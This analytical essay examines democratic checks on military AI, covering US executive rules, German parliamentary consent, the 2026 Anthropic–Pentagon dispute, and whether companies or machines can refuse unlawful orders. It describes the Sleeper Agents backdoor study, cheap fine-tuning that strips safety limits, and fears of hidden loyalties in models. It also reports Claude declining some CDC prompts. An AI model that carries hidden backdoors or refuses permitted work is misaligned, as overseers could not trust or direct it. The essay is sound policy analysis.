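Even the count of AI projects may be incomplete. In 2022 the GAO found that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out classified work. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* notes that the Pentagon doesn't have to submit the list of AI uses required of other agencies. Eleven of those agencies reported 1,110 uses in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before.

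### Rules a president can change alone

In her July 2025 review of Deeks's book, Patel wanted to build on a memorandum that President Biden had signed in October 2024. The memorandum required agencies to list their high-impact national security AI every year and oversight staff to write annual reports, with public versions where practicable. Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11.

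The new White House memorandum orders agencies to adopt AI faster and to test their systems. It forbids them to use AI to censor free speech or carry out unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for meeting these obligations. The memorandum also requires contracts or other measures to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on. This requirement removes one of Deeks's outside checks.

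The memorandum requires agencies to report certain exceptions, but only to two of the president's advisers. It does not require them to report to Congress, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Trump also ordered a classified annex and a new policy on the governance of national security AI, both within 90 days. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismissed the passages on civil liberties as lip service. That may be too harsh, because an agency head who broke the rules would be disobeying the president. But the memorandum makes agencies answer to the president, which would be little use if the president wanted the rules broken.

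The same 90-day deadline applied to updating the Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons. That deadline passed on 3 September, and the department doesn't appear to have published a new version.

Most American rules written specifically for military AI come from the executive:

| Rule | Main requirement | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum of June 2026 | Faster adoption, testing, lawful use | President |
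| Directive on autonomous weapons | Appropriate human judgment; approval by senior officials | Defence secretary |
| Responsible AI tenets | Oversight and monitoring | Defence Department |
| Defence acts for 2024 and 2025 | Notice to Congress within 30 days of changes to the directive; yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029 | Congress |
| Covert action law | Written presidential approval; notice to committees | Congress |
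| War Powers Resolution | Reports to Congress; time limit on unauthorised hostilities | Congress |

Criminal law and the law of war also apply whatever weapon a soldier uses. But the statutes in the table mostly entitle Congress to information, and none requires a person to approve an air strike. Senator Kelly's proposal would go some way towards requiring this if it became law. The tenets are even weaker than the directive because they are in a memo and not a department instruction, as Alissa Czyz, who led the GAO's review, points out.

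The president has a large advantage in any dispute over these rules. He can replace a memorandum by signing a new one, but Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to restore what he removed over his veto. The public may not see the change. It learned of the April targeting doctrine, for example, only through a news report.

### German soldiers and the Bundestag

Germany gives its parliament, the Bundestag, a much stronger position. The Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the Bundestag's consent, normally in advance, to send troops on armed operations abroad. Under a 2005 law, each request must state the mission, area, duration, cost, military capabilities and maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can't amend a request, but it can reject it or later withdraw its consent.

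The American government argued that it didn't need a vote on its military operation in Libya because its forces were in little danger. That argument would probably fail in Germany, where the legal test is whether soldiers are involved in an armed operation, or likely to be. In 2003 German crew members flew in NATO radar aircraft over Turkey during the Iraq war. The aircraft were unarmed, but in 2008 the court held that the government should have asked for consent. It explained that people can be involved in an armed operation without carrying weapons, for example by supplying information for the use of force.

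By that reasoning, the law covers a drone crew in Germany that attacks someone abroad. It probably also covers an officer who launches an autonomous weapon and then leaves it alone, though the court hasn't ruled on such a weapon. Because the law's definition refers to soldiers, it would be hardest to apply to a system that civilians or a contractor operated, or that could start an operation by itself.

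Automation could also make a deployment look minor. Under the law's simplified procedure for small, low-intensity deployments, the Bundestag consents automatically unless a parliamentary group or 5% of members object within seven days. One test is whether the number of soldiers is small. Forty operators with 2,000 drones would pass this test more easily than 2,000 infantry, although the government would still have to show that the mission was of little importance and not part of a war.

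Fast operations can also escape parliamentary approval. In 2011 German soldiers flew into Libya and rescued civilians before the Bundestag could vote. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2015 that the government may act first in an emergency and need not seek consent for an operation that is already over, though it must promptly give the Bundestag a full account. An automated cyberattack could begin and end in minutes, before the Bundestag could vote on it.

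A parliament's consent to a deployment doesn't usually cover the software the soldiers use. A mandate may allow armed reconnaissance without specifying how long an officer must spend reviewing a proposed target. The Bundestag's budget committee has more influence over such matters, because it has long had to approve defence contracts worth more than €25 million and can attach conditions to them.

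The requirement for parliamentary consent has rarely, if ever, stopped a mission, because a government usually controls a majority. In November 2001, German Chancellor Gerhard Schröder combined a vote on sending troops to the war on terrorism with a vote of confidence in himself, and won narrowly. Having to hold a vote may still deter governments from proposing missions their own members of parliament would dislike, and it makes governments put their reasons on record.

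German opposition parties can also make the defence committee open an inquiry if they hold a quarter of its seats, a power that an American minority lacks. In September 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan, Georg Klein, had American aircraft bomb two stolen fuel trucks near Kunduz, killing around 100 people, many of them civilians. That November a newspaper published details of a military report that the ministry had kept secret. The armed forces chief and the former defence minister lost their posts, and the committee opened an inquiry. Recordings showed that the pilots had offered to fly low over the trucks as a warning and that the Germans on the ground had declined, but the committee had to question Klein to find out why.

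## Whether companies and machines can refuse in place of soldiers

A soldier who refuses to fire can stop a killing before any committee knows about it. If a government replaces soldiers with software, the company that makes the software might refuse to supply it or build it not to carry out certain orders. The American government and the AI company Anthropic spent much of 2026 in court over both possibilities.

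### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

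That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude on its own AI platform and asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In a January 2026 memo, Hegseth ordered a similar clause for every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance laws with AI in mind.

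The phrase "all lawful uses" already excludes unlawful spying, but most people's privacy may also have depended on a shortage of analysts. Suppose an agency can lawfully buy phone location records, and an analyst needs a day to work out one person's friends, religion and politics from them. A hundred analysts could cover 25,000 people a year and would need more than 13,000 years to cover the whole country. Software might do it in weeks without breaking any law.

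On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but that no supplier would hold a veto over his department. He gave them three days to accept. Otherwise he would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

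Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Her case concerned a statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that the statute refers to covert attacks, and that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Part of her evidence was an email from Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

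On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Neomi Rao joined it and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Stanciuc 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The statute (41 U.S.C. § 4713) covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counted as manipulation whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, LexBlog reports. In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" comes after words about sabotage and malice and should mean something similarly hostile. She warned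 that the government could otherwise exclude any contractor that enforced lawful terms officials disliked.

Each court could be right about the statute it applied, and the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. The majority saw a contract dispute, since the Pentagon had kept working with Anthropic through the company's years of public advocacy for AI safety. A contract dispute is a plausible reason for keeping Claude out of military systems, but Lin's finding of retaliation is a more convincing explanation for Hegseth's ban on contractors having any dealings with Anthropic, even unrelated to defence.

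Contractors therefore can't use Claude in their Pentagon work, but they can use it elsewhere, and other agencies can still buy it (MeriTalk). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that reaches every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases is a small sample.

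### How much a supplier can stop

Anthropic's two limits existed only in its contract. The company could not enforce them technically, see how the Pentagon used Claude, or alter or switch off a model it had delivered. Law&Crime reported that a government lawyer told the appeals court Anthropic had the technical ability to intervene. However, Lin's order records that the government offered no evidence of this in California.

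A supplier that wants to know how its product is being used has to ask, and asking can make the customer distrust it. An Anthropic executive once questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to another contractor. Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael still cited the question as a reason for distrust.

The Pentagon also had time to find alternatives. It used Claude in the war against Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By June, Michael said, the department had completed about two thirds of its move to other suppliers. These include OpenAI and Google, according to MeriTalk.

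Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allowed the Pentagon to use the company's AI for all lawful purposes, but barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The defence secretary can rewrite department policy, so this limit is weaker than the one Anthropic wanted. In a leaked memo to his staff, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a competitor and had just made a deal that he had failed to make.

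A government that needs only one willing supplier can ignore the companies that refuse. Suppose five companies could do the job and each has an 80% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. All five will refuse only 33% of the time. If each has a 30% chance of refusing, they will stop the government about once in 400 attempts. In the earlier example of a crackdown that needed eight of ten army units, refusals stopped it 62% of the time when each unit had the same 30% chance of refusing.

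In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on software to analyse drone video for the Pentagon's Project Maven, and Google let the contract expire. The Pentagon continued with other companies and expanded Maven into the targeting system it uses today. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

The protest did show that a company's employees, and not only its directors, can refuse. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, companies that stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion. A leading AI researcher is much harder to replace than a rifleman, so a few dozen resignations might worry a company more than the same number of desertions would worry an army.

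In some other countries, suppliers have less freedom to refuse. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. A Chinese company that publicly criticised the army's plans could hardly expect a court to protect it. A government can also use models that anyone can download. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on Meta's Llama model, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

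The United States is also trying to depend less on suppliers' consent, through Hegseth's contract clause and the June 2026 memorandum's ban on military AI that a supplier can disable. The ban has a sound military reason, since an enemy could bribe or hack a supplier to disable the AI. But the ban would also leave a supplier unable to stop an illegal use it had discovered.

### Whether a company should set the limits

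Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but not the head of an AI company. The acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, relied on this principle when he wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". A company may also choose limits that many citizens would reject. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused Ukraine's request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Even people who think he was right to worry about escalation may not want a businessman to make such a decision for a country at war.

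Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that stays in a vital military system while reserving control over lawful uses, because commanders can't be sure the system will be available. Michael gave an example in a court declaration, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander could wait for such a call with a missile on the way. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy, but having to phone for exceptions would be reason enough for a military customer to look elsewhere.

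Anthropic replies that it never tried to control what the military did without Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. American doctors' ethical code similarly forbids them to take part in executions, but states carry out executions anyway. A company that declines a task makes it harder for the government to do, but not impossible.

The promise to use Claude only lawfully also offers less protection than it seems to, because the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, as they did over Libya. No statute required a person to approve air strikes, so Anthropic's contract was one of the few limits the department could not change by itself.

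Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, thinks neither side should set these limits. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he objects to a few powerful people deciding how exposed citizens are to surveillance in "closed-door contract negotiations". He blames Congress for failing to pass privacy laws and leaving people to rely on the whims of companies.

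Guariglia is right that Congress should decide. A statute would apply to every supplier, voters could read it, and its enforcement would not depend on a company that can't see what its customer is doing. Congress might also expressly authorise the uses Anthropic refused. Anthropic could still decline the work, but it could no longer say that its contract filled a gap in the law. Until Congress acts, a contractual limit is better than none for people who fear these uses, though a rival can undo its effect by accepting the government's terms.

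### Machines built to refuse

A machine refuses an order only in the sense that its design keeps it from carrying the order out. A simple example is the electronic locks that the United States has put on nuclear weapons since the 1960s, which prevent the weapons from working without a code. The locks protect against a rogue officer, but not against a president who gives a terrible order through the proper channels.

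In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack before a weapon fired. It would allow the attack only if the rules of engagement called for it and the law of war did not forbid it. Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott later made a more modest proposal for a weapon that would recognise protected people and objects, such as a hospital marked with a red cross, and hold fire even if a person had ordered the attack. This would need much less legal judgement, but an enemy could exploit it by painting red crosses on its tanks.

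Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors set out a broader plan in *Law-Following AI* (2025). It concerns AI agents, meaning systems that can carry out long tasks on a person's behalf:

1. Governments will give AI agents work that officials and soldiers now do.
2. An agent that is loyal only to the person in charge will break the law whenever that person wants it to. O'Keefe and his co-authors call such agents "AI henchmen".
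3. Human henchmen have a conscience and fear prison, and neither restrains software.
4. The law should therefore place duties on AI agents directly, without giving them rights, and developers should design them to refuse illegal orders.
5. Governments should use only law-following agents where the stakes are high.

Designing AI agents to follow the law partly answers the complaint that companies have no mandate. Anthropic refused under its own terms of service, while a law-following agent would refuse under rules that legislators had passed. A president could still order the agent to do anything lawful, including things the developer disliked. Such agents would be the opposite of robots trained to obey a single leader, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear could carry out a coup.

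The appeals court's ruling creates an obstacle to refusal by companies and machines. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude would not answer some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Stanciuc notes the court's finding that such restrictions had stopped Claude more than once from doing what government users asked. If training a model to decline tasks counts as manipulation, a supplier that adds refusals on its own initiative gives the government a reason to exclude it. The supplier would be much safer if Congress or the Pentagon had asked for the refusals.

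### An ambiguous order, a disputed election and a bad law

Soldiers normally have to obey an order whose legality is doubtful and refuse one that is clearly criminal. An Israeli court famously stated this rule after the massacre at Kafr Qasim in October 1956. A commander had ordered border police to shoot anyone outdoors in several Arab villages after a new curfew began at five o'clock. Many villagers were already at work and had not heard about the curfew. At Kafr Qasim, police shot dead nearly 50 people on their way home. In other villages, officers under the same order let latecomers through. The court held that a soldier must refuse an order so plainly unlawful that a black flag seems to fly over it.

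An automated force might have classified the order as criminal, especially if its designers had included a rule against killing unarmed people over a curfew. But if it had classified the order as an ordinary security measure, the same software would have made the same mistake in every village. The officers' different judgements saved lives because one man's decision to shoot did not bind the others.

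A designer also has to decide how sure the machine must be before it refuses. Suppose commanders give 100,000 orders, of which 100 are unlawful. The machine refuses 90 of those, but also 0.5% of the lawful ones, or about 500. Only about 15% of its refusals would be justified. Commanders would soon demand a way to override it, and after a few hundred mistakes they would use the override without much thought. A better design might require a second official outside the chain of command to approve each override. Even then, a commander could avoid a refusal by dividing an unlawful operation into parts that each look lawful, with one drone following the victims, another blocking the road and a third receiving a report that armed men are approaching.

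A disputed election is a harder case, because it may be unclear who is entitled to give the machine orders. After Ivory Coast's presidential election in November 2010, the electoral commission declared Alassane Ouattara the winner. The Constitutional Council, led by an ally of President Laurent Gbagbo, threw out votes from areas that supported Ouattara and declared that Gbagbo had won. The United Nations and most foreign governments recognised Ouattara. About 3,000 people died in the violence before Ouattara's forces captured Gbagbo in April 2011.

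A machine programmed to accept the highest court's ruling would have fought for Gbagbo, and one programmed to accept the electoral commission's count would have fought for Ouattara. In another election, though, the commission might be the corrupt body. Standing down whenever official bodies disagreed would probably be the safest rule for a weapon, but it would still favour whichever side had more human fighters, and it would give a plotter a reason to create a dispute.

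Following the law gives no protection if the law permits the abuse. In 1942 the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. President Roosevelt had authorised the army to remove people, Congress made disobedience a crime, and the Supreme Court upheld the removal order in 1944. A machine that followed the law would have rounded the families up. Human soldiers did so with very little resistance, so this case doesn't show that people are a better safeguard.

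O'Keefe and his co-authors don't claim that obeying the law is enough to make an AI agent good. A designer could add moral limits beyond the law, but would then face the government's objection to Anthropic, that nobody elected the people who chose the limits. Human rights treaties might be a compromise, because governments have publicly accepted them, though governments disagree about what they require.

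### Who writes, changes and checks the rule

Legislators may write the law, but engineers have to turn it into software behaviour. In the experiment that Deeks describes, programmers disagreed even about speeding rules, and "Do not fire on peaceful protesters" leaves far more to interpretation. Someone also has to supply the facts that the software relies on. If the interior ministry maintains the list of terrorist organisations, it can make the machine classify an illegal arrest as legal by adding a name to the list.

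A machine's rules may be very easy to change. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that further training on just ten harmful examples, costing less than 20 cents, removed most of the safety limits from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models may be more resistant, but a government that has a copy of the model can try many other methods. Manufacturers can also remove limits themselves. In January 2025 the Chinese drone manufacturer DJI stopped automatically preventing its drones in the United States from flying into restricted areas, such as those around airports, and now shows pilots a warning that they can dismiss. An army that wanted to remove its soldiers' reluctance to shoot at their neighbours would need years of training or recruits from elsewhere.

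Checking that a weapon would refuse unlawful orders is the least developed part of these proposals. If a weapon refuses 3,000 unlawful test orders in a row, an inspector can be 95% confident that it would obey fewer than one in 1,000 similar orders, but orders in a real crisis might differ from those in the test. A designer could also secretly make the weapon obey unlawful orders under a condition that the tests never include. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations trained language models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour.

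In his memo, Michael raised the same problem from the government's side, fearing that a hostile company might have put hidden biases or backdoors in Claude. Lin found no evidence of this and noted that the Pentagon tested each model before using it. Citizens have a similar reason to fear hidden obedience in a model that their government controls, but they can't test it. They would need inspectors who have access to the model, can confirm that the weapon uses the version they tested, and are protected from dismissal by the officials they inspect.

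### Soldier, supplier and machine compared

| | Soldier | Supplier | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Has a conscience and interests of his own, but risks prison or death | Has its own owners and income, but can lose contracts | Has only the limits that its makers and controllers leave in place |
| Knowledge of the act | Often sees the target and hears the order | Usually learns little after delivery | Has the order and sensor data, perhaps for only part of an operation |
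| Separate deciders | Often hundreds or thousands | A handful of companies, plus their key staff | One for each independently designed model, however many copies exist |
| Answerability to citizens | Courts-martial, and a chain of command that leads to parliament | Courts and shareholders; voters only through legislation | None of its own; people must answer for its design and use |

A supplier's independence depends on how much it needs the government's money. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. Its agreement with the Pentagon was far smaller, at $200 million, although the company says the exclusion has cost it billions in lost business. A drone manufacturer whose only customer is the army could not afford such a dispute. But listing also gives Anthropic shareholders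 who may care more about lost sales than about autonomous weapons.

A government could restore some variety among machines by using models from different makers. It might, for example, require two of three models to approve each order. This would protect against a flaw or secret loyalty in one model, but less well against mistakes that all three had learned from similar training data. It would also cost more and take longer. A government that found the requirement inconvenient could drop it much more quickly and quietly than it could remove hundreds of independent-minded officers.

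Soldiers, companies and machines are all unsatisfactory representatives of the public. Soldiers may refuse because they support a coup, and companies because they fear bad publicity. Legislators can at least debate a machine's rule before anyone uses the machine, which they cannot do with a soldier's conscience. They could also require the army to report every refused order and every override to a parliamentary committee within days, whereas a parliament seldom hears about it when a soldier quietly lets someone go.
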